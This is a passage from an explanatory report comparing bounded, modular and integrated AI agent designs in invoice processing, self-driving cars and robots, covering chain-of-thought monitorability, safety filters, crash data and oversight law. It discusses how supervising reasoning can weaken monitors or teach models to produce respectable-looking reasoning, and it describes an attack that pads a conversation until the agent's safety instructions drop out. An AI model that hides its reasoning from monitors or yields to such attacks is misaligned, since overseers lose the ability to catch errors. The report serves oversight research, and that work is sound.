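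There are also arguments against always protecting the chain of thought. Supervising a model's reasoning directly can damage monitorability, as in the coding example, but Korbak and colleagues think it might also make models reason more safely. This could be worthwhile if misconduct became much rarer and the monitor only slightly less effective. If m is the rate of misconduct and s is the share detected, the rate of undetected misconduct is m(1 − s). Cutting m from 1% to 0.2% while s falls from 90% to 70% reduces undetected misconduct from 0.1% to 0.06%. But a developer needs a reliable estimate of m to judge this, and part of the evidence for m comes from reading the reasoning.

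Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher took a firmer position in an open letter after OpenAI fired them around the start of October 2026. They argued that companies should not make changes that further reduce monitorability as long as they rely on it for safety. Korbak believes he was fired because of his warnings about monitorability, while OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that raising concerns had nothing to do with the firings. In September, Pachocki had said he was also worried about monitorability but that OpenAI had not weakened it much.

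Part of the difficulty is that a developer that keeps its model's reasoning readable pays for the extra computation, while the benefits go to others. A competitor that doesn't can offer a faster or cheaper product. A limit shared by all developers would remove some of this competitive pressure. It would work better if it capped how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, as measured in AISI's maths test, than if it banned a particular architecture, because better pretraining can have the same effect as extra depth.

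The invoice company can't set such a limit, and it may not be able to read the reasoning, because some providers keep it private. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against publishing it, because public reasoning might push developers to train it to look respectable. The company can ask its provider whether a monitor reads the reasoning before each payment, and how many planted violations that monitor caught with the current version of the model.

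## Robots and vehicles: separate modules or one learned controller

The case for integrated agents is strongest in physical control, because actions often can't wait for review and much of what a driver or a robot hand responds to, such as a cup starting to slip, is hard to put into words. A runtime can hold a payment for a few seconds while a monitor reads the reasoning behind it, but a car about to hit a cyclist has to react immediately. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, integrated agents should do best where feedback is plentiful. The paper contrasts language-model agents with nervous systems, in which fast loops in the spinal cord and brainstem keep an animal upright and breathing while slower circuits above them choose what it does. Neurons in the spinal cord can control muscles without information about where the animal is going.

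This is stronger evidence for closely connecting fast and slow control than for using a single undivided controller. Many recent cars and robots have a fast part and a slow part, but people can read what passes between the two in only some of them.

### What an engineer can inspect in a car

A modular driving stack has four stages. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the vehicle's trajectory, a path with timings, and control turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

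Suppose the car turns left and nearly hits an oncoming van. An engineer can replay the recording, check each stage's output and find that perception estimated the van's speed at 14 metres per second when it was 15. The engineer can then enter the true speed and rerun the later stages. If the car now waits, the fault was in perception. Errors also pass from one module to the next. After three seconds, an error of one metre per second puts the van three metres from its predicted position, even if the prediction stage makes no error of its own.

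Modules can also lose information. If the perception module passes on only its most likely label, "plastic bag", when the object might be a lump of concrete, the planner will route the vehicle over it. Engineers can pass on the probabilities instead, but the planner then has to consider many more possibilities. Ten objects with two interpretations each make 1,024 versions of the scene.

An end-to-end system learns the whole path from sensors to action. Let z be what the early layers compute from the camera images, θ the weights of those layers, a the action and L the penalty for bad driving. Training adjusts θ according to

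∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂a × ∂a/∂z × ∂z/∂θ

In an end-to-end driving system, the gradients flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs", as Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, wrote in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. The early layers therefore learn whatever improves the driving. A perception module trained separately may instead be penalised as much for misplacing a car behind a fence as for misplacing one in the vehicle's own lane.

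Elluswamy gave the fullest account of Tesla's design in an October 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*. Tesla had earlier used explicit modules, which he said were much easier to debug. It gave them up partly because programmers could not write down what people want from a driver. He gave the example of a car crossing into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Programmers would have to specify how bad the puddle is compared with driving in the oncoming lane, which depends on visibility and traffic. He also said that the boundary between perception and planning is ill-defined and loses information, and that a single network takes a predictable time to run, while the running time of branching code can vary.

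The same network can also produce readable outputs, including a 3D map of the scene, the state of the traffic lights and an explanation in words. Engineers use these for debugging, but Elluswamy called them auxiliary and said that only the control actions ultimately matter. A correct outline of a pedestrian therefore doesn't prove that the network braked because of the pedestrian, and editing the outline wouldn't fix the driving. Engineers usually fix a failure by collecting examples of it, retraining the network, and replaying old failures in a simulator. In one replay, a newer network moved away from a pedestrian much earlier than the version that had passed too close. But retraining can change behaviour anywhere, so engineers also have to repeat the other tests.

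A network with this much freedom can also learn to rely on accidental patterns, like the backgrounds that misled the bird classifiers. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of input comes to about two billion tokens, from which the network has to produce two, for steering and acceleration. An input that large will contain many such patterns. Tesla tries to address this by selecting rare and varied situations from the data its very large fleet collects.

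Tesla has since replaced the explicit model signals on the driver's display with a generated view of the drive, according to the version 15 release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Tesla says this lets the driver see and control what the software is planning. The generated view may be easier to follow, but it is useful for oversight only if it is wrong when the driving network is wrong. If the network has missed a cyclist and the view still shows one, the driver has less reason to brake. The release notes give no figure for how often the two disagree.

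### Hybrids at Waymo and Wayve

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design between separate modules and a single learned controller. Its large components exchange learned vectors and are trained together from end to end. A fast component combines data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and radar. A slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For instance, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the slower model can prompt the car to take another route. A third component uses both outputs to generate the car's trajectory.

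The components also produce readable objects and road layouts, which Waymo uses to check the car's decisions, run simulations and score the driving. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that engineers who know what was in a scene can test whether the fast component found all of it. The trajectory also depends on the learned vectors, so the object list only partly explains a decision. Waymo's co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, said the vectors are there because nobody can "just enumerate a set of variables" sufficient for good driving. He therefore accepts much of the case for learned control, but still argues that a single undivided network is inadequate for driverless service at scale.

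According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that break them before the car moves. Waymo calls this a hard backstop, but the layer is itself partly learned, and Waymo gives no figures in the post for how often it intervenes or what it misses. Waymo also says that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and poor at spatial reasoning, so it uses them only for the slower part of the driving task.

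Wayve, a British company, says its system is one foundation model that handles the whole driving task and adapts easily to new cities. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram but no public explanation of what it does. The publication suspects that all three companies' designs differ less than their marketing suggests. This seems likely, because Waymo has an interest in claiming that driverless cars need more than one big network, as its software chief did in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), and its rivals have an interest in claiming the opposite.

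The term "end-to-end" causes part of the confusion. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov uses it to mean training in which error signals pass through the whole network, which is also possible when the network has separate modules. Designers can decide separately whether people can read anything between the modules. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) makes the last step readable. Its end-to-end driver proposes several trajectories and predicts readable scores for each, such as safety and efficiency. Changing the weight given to each score changes the driving style, but the scores are themselves a network's predictions and can be wrong.

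### What the crash data can and can't show

Waymo publishes the largest set of driverless safety data, covering 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Its cars had about 0.01 crashes with serious injuries per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers on similar roads, or roughly three such crashes instead of 58 over the full distance. Crashes with any injury were 82% less frequent. The reduction was 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections but only 48% for rear-end collisions, since a car can't always avoid being hit from behind.

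Waymo did this analysis itself, using crash reports that federal rules require, but other work supports the general result. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study by Kusano and colleagues, published in a journal of traffic injury research, that found 80% fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains very little of the difference.

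Waymo's comparison is limited mainly by where the cars drove. It leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution the data come only from urban roads that Waymo had already mapped.

Tesla's figures are much harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles of robotaxi service in Austin up to mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for an average driver is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. The gap is unlikely to be chance, since the 95% interval for 14 crashes runs from about one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. But robotaxi operators have to report very minor contacts that human drivers often don't. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, adds that Tesla had safety monitors in the cars and heavily redacted its crash reports, so outsiders can't tell how many crashes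 were the software's fault.

According to Electrek, Tesla also reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles for its supervised system, against one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Because a person was supervising, Tesla's figure measures the driver and the software together. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman points out that the American average reflects cars more than 12 years old, and argues that none of Tesla's safety claims are sound once the fine print is considered.

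Waymo also has lidar and radar, detailed maps and different routes, so its better record can't be credited to readable modules alone. The sensors alone could make a large difference. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that in March 2026 US regulators escalated an investigation of nine Tesla crashes in which the cameras had failed to pick out hazards in fog and other poor conditions. A modular system with the same cameras might have missed the same hazards. Waymo's record shows that a hybrid can drive very safely on the roads it serves, but a test of the architecture would have to run both designs with the same sensors on the same roads.

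In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found that a simple rule-based planner drove better than the learned planners of the time in simulations where traffic responded to the car. Learned planners have improved since. The study also couldn't test whether separate modules lose information, because every planner received accurate lists of objects.

### Words, vectors or one network in robots

Robot designers can compare these links more directly, because they can often change the software and keep the same arm. The simplest design has no link, and a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement. OpenVLA, which Kim and colleagues released in 2024, divides each dimension of movement into 256 steps and writes an action as seven tokens. It learned from about 970,000 demonstrations and succeeded 16.5 percentage points more often than RT-2-X, a model about eight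 times its size, across 29 tasks. Its output is discrete, as a tool call is, but an overseer can tell from it only where the arm will move, not why.

Physical Intelligence's π series produces smooth movements in short batches, at up to 50 movements a second. Google's Gemini Robotics puts most of its network in a data centre and a small decoder on the robot. The 2025 version took about a quarter of a second to respond to a camera image, but batches again allowed 50 movements a second. Batches hide the delay as long as nothing unexpected happens. If a robot carries out 25 movements before it uses a new image, it can spend half a second reaching for a cup that someone has moved.

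Other designs keep a planner separate and have it issue commands in words. In RT-H (Belkhale et al., 2024), the network first writes a short phrase such as "move arm forward", then produces the movement from the phrase, the task and the image. Its success rate was about 15 percentage points higher than that of RT-2, a similar model that doesn't use the phrases. A person can also correct the robot as it works by replacing the phrase. Training on 30 corrected attempts per task raised RT-H's success rate from 40% to 63%, and it did much better than a model that learned from people moving the arm by remote control. A plausible reason is that the robot could already make movements such as moving left and only had to learn when to use them.

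Hi Robot, which Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, uses longer commands. A vision-language model turns a request such as "make me a sandwich without tomatoes" into steps such as "pick up the lettuce", and a π model carries them out. People can interrupt the robot in ordinary speech. Hi Robot followed instructions about 40 points more accurately than a version with GPT-4o as the planner. That comparison favours a planner trained for the robot, but both versions used words, so it can't show whether words are the best way to connect the planner to the controller.

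In other designs, the planner passes the controller a learned vector. Latent Codes as Bridges, a 2024 method, adds a special token to a language model and sends that token's vector to the controller. In simulated tasks, it did better than versions that sent written commands. Training signals can pass from the controller back to the planner through a vector, which is difficult through text. The gain may therefore come from joint training as well as from the extra information in the vector.

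Figure's Helix, a 2025 system for humanoid robots, works similarly. A planner with 7 billion parameters updates the vector seven to nine times a second, and a controller with 80 million parameters sends 200 commands a second, so each vector guides 22 to 29 commands. Figure's demonstrations are evidence that the design works at speed, but Figure didn't present success rates from controlled trials that would show how reliably it works.

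| Design | What reaches the controller | How a person can correct it during a task |
|---|---|---|
| RT-H | A phrase for the next movement, with the task and image | Replace the phrase |
| Hi Robot | A written command for the next step, with the image | Speak to the planner |
| Latent Codes as Bridges, Helix | A learned vector, with the image | Change the instruction, or take over |
| OpenVLA | No separate message | Change the instruction, or take over |

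RT-H's controller receives the image as well as the readable phrase, so the image can affect the movement in ways the phrase doesn't show. Some concept bottlenecks have a similar side channel. The phrase "move arm forward" won't explain why the arm veers towards a glass, but without the image the controller couldn't adjust for the glass at all. The phrases do influence the movement, since correcting them works.

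### When readable steps improve performance

Writing out more of its reasoning can help a robot as well as its overseer. Zawalski and colleagues (2024) trained OpenVLA to write a plan, the current step, the next movement and the positions of the gripper and objects before each action. This method, called embodied chain-of-thought, raised success by 28 percentage points on tasks with unfamiliar objects, scenes and instructions, without new robot demonstrations. An overseer can see that the model has located the wrong object before the arm reaches it.

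Writing out a plan slows the robot because the model generates about 350 tokens per action instead of seven. The robot can reuse a plan for several movements to recover some of the lost speed, but the plan is then slightly out of date.

Robots may get much of the benefit of written reasoning without writing anything while they work. Chen and colleagues (2025) trained robots on written reasoning and then let them skip it when performing tasks. The robots kept most of the improvement and ran about three times as fast. Physical Intelligence found something similar with π0.5, a model that writes its next step before moving. The full model did best in unfamiliar homes, but the runner-up was a version that had learned from the written steps and didn't produce them during the task. Training on readable steps clearly helped in both cases, but a developer who cares only about success and speed may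 then switch them off. The overseer would lose the text even though it never reduced the robot's ability.

Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, still writes out its reasoning at run time, and Google reported better results with this reasoning on tasks with several steps. The benefit may therefore depend on how long and complicated the task is.

Written reasoning can also be mere commentary. *Hint-AD* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier driving systems whose explanations had no connection to the system's intermediate results, and instead generates the explanation from those results. This makes it more likely that a sentence about a pedestrian reflects what the network detected, but no more likely that the detection affected the driving.

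Learned control does not guarantee robustness to disturbance either. LIBERO-Plus, a 2025 test, made modest changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting position in a popular simulated benchmark on which vision-language-action models had succeeded about 95% of the time. Their success rate fell below 30%. Changes to the instruction affected the models less, but they often ignored the instruction altogether, so their high benchmark scores do not show that people can steer them.

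Training on physical experience seems to help. Physical Intelligence trained its November 2025 model, π*0.6, on the model's own attempts and on corrections from people who took over by remote control when it went wrong. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this training more than doubled the number completed per hour and cut the failure rate by about half. However, these corrections steer the robot only after retraining, whereas a new phrase in RT-H changes the next movement. Zhu and Cai conclude that research on robots has shown what is feasible in limited settings, but not that robots can work reliably without supervision in open ones, and these results give little reason to disagree.

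### Learned states that nobody needs to read

The internal state of a world-model agent can work very well for control and still mean nothing to an overseer. These agents learn to predict the consequences of actions, then use those predictions to plan or practise. MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind published in full in 2020, turns its observations into a vector s, predicts the next vector and reward for each possible action, and estimates from each vector which moves are good and how valuable the position is. It is trained to predict rewards, values and moves accurately, and s never has to resemble the board. If someone scrambled every vector with a reversible code φ and adjusted the rest of the network to undo it, the state would become φ(s), but every prediction and move would stay the same. These training targets therefore don't favour a readable s over a scrambled one. Dreamer,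 a related series of agents by Hafner and colleagues, also learns to reconstruct images from its states, so people can watch a blurry film of a future it predicts. But the controller acts on the vectors, which may contain information the film doesn't show.

### Oversight when control is learned

Overseers can still test what a learned controller does, but testing for rare accidents takes a great deal of driving. If human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, a new system must drive about 14 million miles without one before its owner can be 95% confident that it does better (−ln 0.05 / 0.21 ≈ 14.3). A software update can then make the result outdated, as with the invoice agent's learned retry habit.

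Simulation is faster, but it is only useful if the other traffic reacts. If engineers replay a recording, the car behind continues as before even when the new software brakes hard. Elluswamy similarly warned that a network can match recorded driving very well and still drive badly. Even a responsive simulator includes only the hazards that its designers or its training data supplied. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, therefore stress the need to define the conditions in which a system may operate, detect when it has left them and switch to a safe fallback. For example, a car might pull over in fog. But the car has to detect the fog first, and the Tesla investigation concerns cars that allegedly failed to warn their drivers in time.

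Researchers can also examine a network with a probe, a small classifier that learns to read one fact from the network's internal states. A probe can show that these states contain information about whether a pedestrian is present, but the controller may still ignore that information. A stronger test is to change the internal state and see how the controller's behavior changes. Häon and colleagues (2025) found directions inside vision-language-action models that corresponded to concepts such as "fast" and "slow", and changed a robot's movements by strengthening them. This method could become a way to steer learned controllers without retraining them. So far, probes detect only what researchers choose to look for, and a probe that worked on one version of a network may not work on the next.

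The third option is a filter between the network and the motors. A common type defines a safety margin h, which is positive when the system is safe, and limits how fast the margin may shrink. If u is the command the network proposes, the filter sends the motors the command u* that is closest to u and satisfies

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state)

with γ between zero and one. Suppose a robot hand must stay at least 20 centimetres from a person and is now 50 centimetres away, so that h is 30 centimetres. With γ at 0.1, the hand may move at most 3 centimetres closer in the next step. If the network asks for 5, the filter allows 3. The allowance shrinks as the hand approaches, so h never reaches zero. This holds whatever the network was trying to do, and engineers can verify it without understanding the network.

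The proof holds only if the measured distance to the person is correct. If the camera misses the person, the filter can't keep the robot away from them. A filter with its own sensor is safer than one that relies on the controller's vision, for the same reason that an independent critic is better than a copy of the planner. The person may also move towards the robot faster than the filter is designed for, or the motors may respond late. Larger margins help with both problems, but they slow the robot down and may keep it too far away to hand someone a tool.

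Like a runtime's permission rules, a filter covers only what someone specified, so a filter that only measures distance won't stop a kitchen robot from pouring cleaning fluid into the soup. Stopping isn't always safe either, since a walking robot may fall over and a car may stop on a railway crossing. According to Al-Refai and colleagues, work on agents in critical systems still makes limited use of formal verification and runtime monitoring, so many systems don't yet have even these partial guarantees.

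In most cars, the last safeguard is a person who can brake. Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that the vehicle has no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. A passenger who sees a hazard that the network has missed can't steer around it, so the correction has to come from the car's software or from someone outside the car.

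## Choosing between bounded, modular and integrated designs

A car without a brake pedal leaves the software to correct mistakes, while a payment system that waits for a clerk lets a person correct them. Either design can be sensible, because a car often has to react before a passenger could, while an invoice can usually wait a few hours. Five features of a job tend to matter most in choosing a design: how much damage an error does and whether anyone can undo it, how fast feedback arrives, how well the work splits into parts, how easily someone can check the result, and how likely hostile input is.

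### Five features of the job

Serious, permanent errors favour a design in which a person or a strict rule can step in before the agent acts. When errors are minor or reversible, it often makes more sense to let the agent act and correct it afterwards. Suppose a payment to the wrong supplier costs a company $4,000 if the money is lost, but nine times out of ten the bank recovers it and the company loses only $50 in staff time. The average cost of the error is then 0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $4,000, or $445. Designers can sometimes make errors easier to reverse. If the company schedules its payments for the next morning, any mistake that someone notices overnight costs almost nothing.

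Al-Refai and colleagues argue that how much checking a system needs depends on the consequences of its actions, whatever kind of model it contains. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), the potential harm from a mistake grows with both the agent's access and the stakes of the task.

Some jobs need a response within a fraction of a second, so control has to sit in something fast, such as a learned controller or simple code close to the motors. In slower jobs, how soon a mistake shows matters more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says agents do well at software because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. Law is harder because a qualified practitioner has to assess the work. Long-range planning is also hard, since nobody knows what the best plan would have been and early errors compound. The case for giving an agent more autonomy,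 rather than requiring approval beforehand, is therefore stronger when feedback is quick.

Quick feedback also gives integrated agents experience to learn from. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* gives the expense of collecting varied interactive data as one reason these agents are still less common than modular ones.

A modular agent suits a job that splits cleanly, because engineers can test each part and contain its faults. Invoice processing splits well, since the order number, the amount and the delivery date give the next step nearly everything it needs. Designers can test a proposed boundary by having an expert do the second half of the job using only what the first half passes on. If the expert keeps asking to see the original document, the first half passes on too little, and the designer should have it pass on more or remove the boundary.

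When an agent's answer is easy to check, understanding how the agent reached it is less important. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of check. Formal checks are decisive within a defined system, as when software verifies a mathematical proof. Empirical checks, such as clinical trials and crash statistics, give probable answers from observation. Software tests are also empirical, because they can miss faults. Social checks are institutional judgments, such as the decision on an appeal against a refused loan.

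An integrated agent is much more acceptable if a formal check covers the outcome that matters. If the only reliable check is for a specialist to redo the work, a bounded service that gathers the evidence may be the better choice, because the specialist will have to spend time on the job either way.

Narrow, external controls are a better fit when an agent faces hostile input. An agent's error rate on ordinary invoices is a poor guide to its error rate on forged ones, because a forger can look for a case the agent gets wrong and exploit it repeatedly. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, describe an attacker who fills a conversation with harmless text until the agent's safety instructions drop out of its input, and then makes the harmful request. A limit enforced by the runtime still applies however long the conversation gets. Wibowo and Polyzos also recommend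 ordinary algorithms for deterministic tasks, which leaves an attacker fewer model calls to manipulate.

The risk increases again when an agent deals with other organisations' agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that the company then can't apply some of the necessary controls, because it can't set rules for an agent that somebody else runs.

The table applies these features to five jobs. The suggested designs are judgments, and a detail of the job could change any of them.

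| Job | Features that matter most | Suggested design |
|---|---|---|
| Paying regular suppliers | Easy to split and check, but forged invoices are likely | Modular, with a strict payment tool |
| Fixing bugs in a test copy of a program | Errors show quickly and are easy to undo | Modular, with wide freedom inside a sandbox |
| Catching a slipping cup | No time for review | Integrated, with a limit on force |
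| Advising on a merger | Very costly errors, slow feedback and no cheap check | Bounded service |
| Deciding on a loan | The applicant may need reasons and an appeal | Bounded service |

The features can also conflict within one job. A self-driving car needs fast control, which favours a learned controller, but driving errors can kill people, which favours outside checks. Designers usually use different control methods for different functions.

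### Mixing designs in one agent

Nowaczyk calls hybrids the most practical template for agents. They combine a fast layer with a slower planning layer, as many robots do. Al-Refai and colleagues find a related division in all four fields they reviewed: power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputing, and communication networks. In power systems, a language model interprets the operator's request and breaks it into tasks. Conventional software calculates how electricity would flow, so the model never has to work out the state of the grid itself.

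For each function, a designer can ask how hard it is to specify the right behaviour and to undo a mistake. A spending limit is easy to specify, and exceeding it may do permanent harm, so it belongs in code. Reading a badly scanned invoice is hard to reduce to rules, but a later check can catch a misread amount, so the network can do it. Judging whether a new supplier is genuine is hard to specify, and a wrong answer may be hard to undo, so a person should decide, using whatever evidence the network can gather.

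Nowaczyk traces most failures in hybrids to poor coordination between the layers, such as unclear authority or missing handover rules. Suppose the network reads the bank details on a forged invoice, the runtime checks that the account number has the right number of digits, and a clerk approves the payment. The clerk may believe the runtime has compared the account with the approved list, while the engineers who built the runtime assumed the clerk would do it. The forger then gets paid even though each part works as intended. The design therefore has to specify who or what has the final say on each decision, and what happens if no answer arrives in time.

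*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that strengthening the boundary with more external checks can improve reliability and oversight but also make the agent more sensitive to the details of its runtime.

### The invoice job in numbers

All figures in this example are invented. Suppose a correctly handled invoice is worth $10 to the company. The bounded service completes 99% of invoices and the integrated agent 98%. The modular agent completes 92% because its strict formats exclude some unusual cases. Multiplying these shares by $10 gives the completed value in the first row.

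| Per invoice | Bounded service | Modular agent | Integrated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed value | $9.90 | $9.20 | $9.80 |
| Cost of oversight | $4.00 | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| Serious errors before checks | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Share of those errors caught | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| Serious errors that get through | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.24% |

Let H be the cost in dollars of a serious error that gets through. The net value of each invoice is

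completed value − cost of oversight − error rate × (1 − share caught) × H

For the three designs, this gives

- bounded service: 5.9 − 0.0010H
- modular agent: 8.7 − 0.0015H
- integrated agent: 9.6 − 0.0024H

The integrated agent makes the fewest serious errors, but its overseers catch so few of them that it leaves the most uncaught. It is still the best choice when H is below $1,000, because its errors then cost too little to outweigh its other advantages. The modular agent is best from $1,000 to $5,600, and the bounded service from $5,600 to $5,900. Above $5,900, none of the three is worth running.

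The bounded service's narrow range depends almost entirely on how many serious errors its reviewers catch. If they catch 79% instead of 80%, the range disappears. If they catch 90%, the bounded service is best from $2,800 to $11,800. If tired reviewers catch only 50%, its net value falls to 5.9 − 0.0025H, which is worse than both alternatives at every value of H. The experiments on automation bias suggest that a company shouldn't assume its reviewers catch 90% without testing them.

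Such a test is practical because the company needs to plant only about 40 errors for each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing reviewers who catch 80% of errors from reviewers who catch 50%. Comparing how often the agents make errors is much harder. The company would need to run about 16,000 invoices through each design to have the same chance of distinguishing an error rate of 0.3% from one of 0.5%.

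A mixed design might do better than all three. Suppose the integrated agent's network reads and matches the invoices, but each payment must go through the modular agent's payment tool. If each part kept its original performance, the net value would be 9.3 − 0.0009H, which is higher than the modular agent's at every value of H and higher than the integrated agent's once H exceeds $200.

But the parts may perform differently when combined. If the strict tool reduced completions to 92%, the mixed design would become better than the integrated agent only at $600. The remaining errors might also be harder to detect. If completions stayed at 98% but the checks caught only 40% of errors, the modular agent would be better than the mixed design above $2,000.

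The company could also send only the largest 5% of invoices to a clerk, since H probably increases with the amount. At $4 per review, the cost would average $0.20 across all invoices, and a clerk with fewer invoices to check may examine each one more carefully.

The calculation uses averages, so it doesn't account for whether errors occur together. With 10,000 invoices a month and H at $2,000, the modular agent lets through about 15 serious errors a month, costing $30,000. The average would be the same if it let through none for 99 months and then a faulty update let through 1,500 in the hundredth, costing $3 million. Many companies could absorb losses of $30,000 a month but would go bankrupt if they lost $3 million at once.

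Catastrophic losses are even harder to include. A one-in-ten-million chance per invoice of losing $50 million costs $5 per invoice on average, more than half the modular agent's value before serious errors. But the company would have to process about 30 million invoices without such a loss to be 95% confident that the chance was below one in ten million. Since it can't measure the risk in time, it would do better to limit the loss, for example with a cap on total daily payments that the agent can't change.

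### What developers and engineers do in practice

The usual advice to developers is to use no more autonomy than the job needs. In its 2024 guide to building agents, Anthropic advised developers to begin with the simplest design that works and add complexity only when it clearly improves results. For the invoice company, this might mean starting with a fixed workflow and using an agent only for invoices the workflow can't handle.

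Nowaczyk suggests introducing an agent in stages, with mock tools, simulators or read-only access before it can take real actions. The invoice agent could spend two months proposing payments while the clerk kept making them. At 10,000 invoices a month, that would produce 20,000 comparisons, enough for the error-rate test above if someone investigated the disagreements. The comparisons would still miss errors that the clerk and the agent both made.

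The July 2026 review by Al-Refai and colleagues finds that the most credible systems in all four fields it covers have bounded autonomy. This term is broader than "bounded service" and includes grid agents that only give advice, agents that act in a sandbox where their actions can be reversed, and robots with a safety filter between the network and the motors. Because all four fields show this pattern, the review concludes that unrestricted autonomy isn't currently viable in critical infrastructure.

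That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. The review gives an overall reading of the literature and doesn't count how many deployed systems use each design. The four fields also had strict safety requirements long before language models, so their engineers would probably have restricted any new technology similarly. Bounded systems also aren't necessarily well protected. The review rated systems on five criteria (safety, robustness, interpretability, auditability and security), and apart from tools built for evaluation, none was strong on more than two or three.

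Coding agents have more freedom. The survey of terminal agents by Bin and colleagues finds that approval steps and sandboxes recur in products such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Within those limits, the model often chooses its own commands. This suits coding because tests reveal many mistakes quickly and developers can usually restore an earlier version. But a command that emails customers or deletes a live database can do permanent harm even if the code is restored, and Bin and colleagues note that mistakes in a persistent workspace can affect later steps.

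They count respect for permissions and other limits as one of seven parts of an agent's competence. But most current tests mainly measure whether the agent completes the task, and they cover recovery and compliance with limits unevenly. A company choosing a coding agent can therefore find many success scores but much less evidence about which agent stays within its permissions.

### What official rules require

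A company that considers only its own losses may choose a design that is worse for everyone else. Suppose a serious error costs $3,000 in total, but the company pays only $800 and its suppliers pay the rest. With H at $800, the integrated agent is worth $7.68 per invoice to the company and the modular agent $7.50, so the company chooses the integrated agent. With H at the full $3,000, the integrated agent is worth $2.40 and the modular agent $4.20. Rules on oversight are one way to make companies take account of harm to others.

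The most detailed general requirement is in the European Union's AI Act. Constantino, in *Accountable AI*, identifies Article 14 as one of its provisions on human oversight. The article covers high-risk systems and requires that people can monitor them, override their outputs and stop them. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the article doesn't prescribe one of the three designs. A modular agent could comply without a person approving each action, as long as someone could understand its behaviour well enough to intervene. The high-risk category includes systems that assess people's credit or select job applicants, but an agent that only pays suppliers would probably fall outside it.

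Most of these duties don't apply yet. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* reported in August 2026 that the first major amendment to the Act had come into force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A company designing an agent now may still want to comply early, because adding a stop control or a usable log later could be expensive.

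The main federal framework in the United States is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* explains that, in this framework, NIST asks organisations to define who oversees an AI system, recognises that some systems may need human oversight, and lists the ability to shut down or modify a system among practical safety measures. The article recommends more oversight for more autonomous systems and a named supervisor for each, as financial regulators have long required for automated systems.

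Naming a supervisor is sensible, but autonomy alone is a poor guide to how much oversight a system needs. An agent that works alone for a week in a sealed test environment may need less oversight than one that takes a single action with a company's bank password.

The US states of Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are also introducing oversight frameworks for AI in government that include impact assessments and human review (Spatola, 2026, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*). Spatola warns that lawmakers may confuse the presence of a reviewer with real judgment, and the reviewer experiments support this concern. A rule could address it by requiring agencies to plant errors and publish how many their reviewers catch. That would be more informative than a statement that a person approved each decision.

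### Whether scrutability should be a requirement

In the invoice calculation, oversight is one factor among several, so a large enough gain in performance can justify giving it up. Legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) reject this approach in *Suspicious Minds*. They argue that advances in capability must not reduce scrutability, meaning people's ability to examine what an AI system does and why, and that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability.

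A designer can trade scrutability against performance or require a minimum level of it. Let P be a design's performance and S its scrutability. A designer who trades them might choose the design with the highest P + wS, where w is the weight given to scrutability. However large w is, a big enough increase in P can compensate for a complete loss of S. A designer who requires a minimum first excludes every design whose S is below it, then chooses the best performer from the rest.

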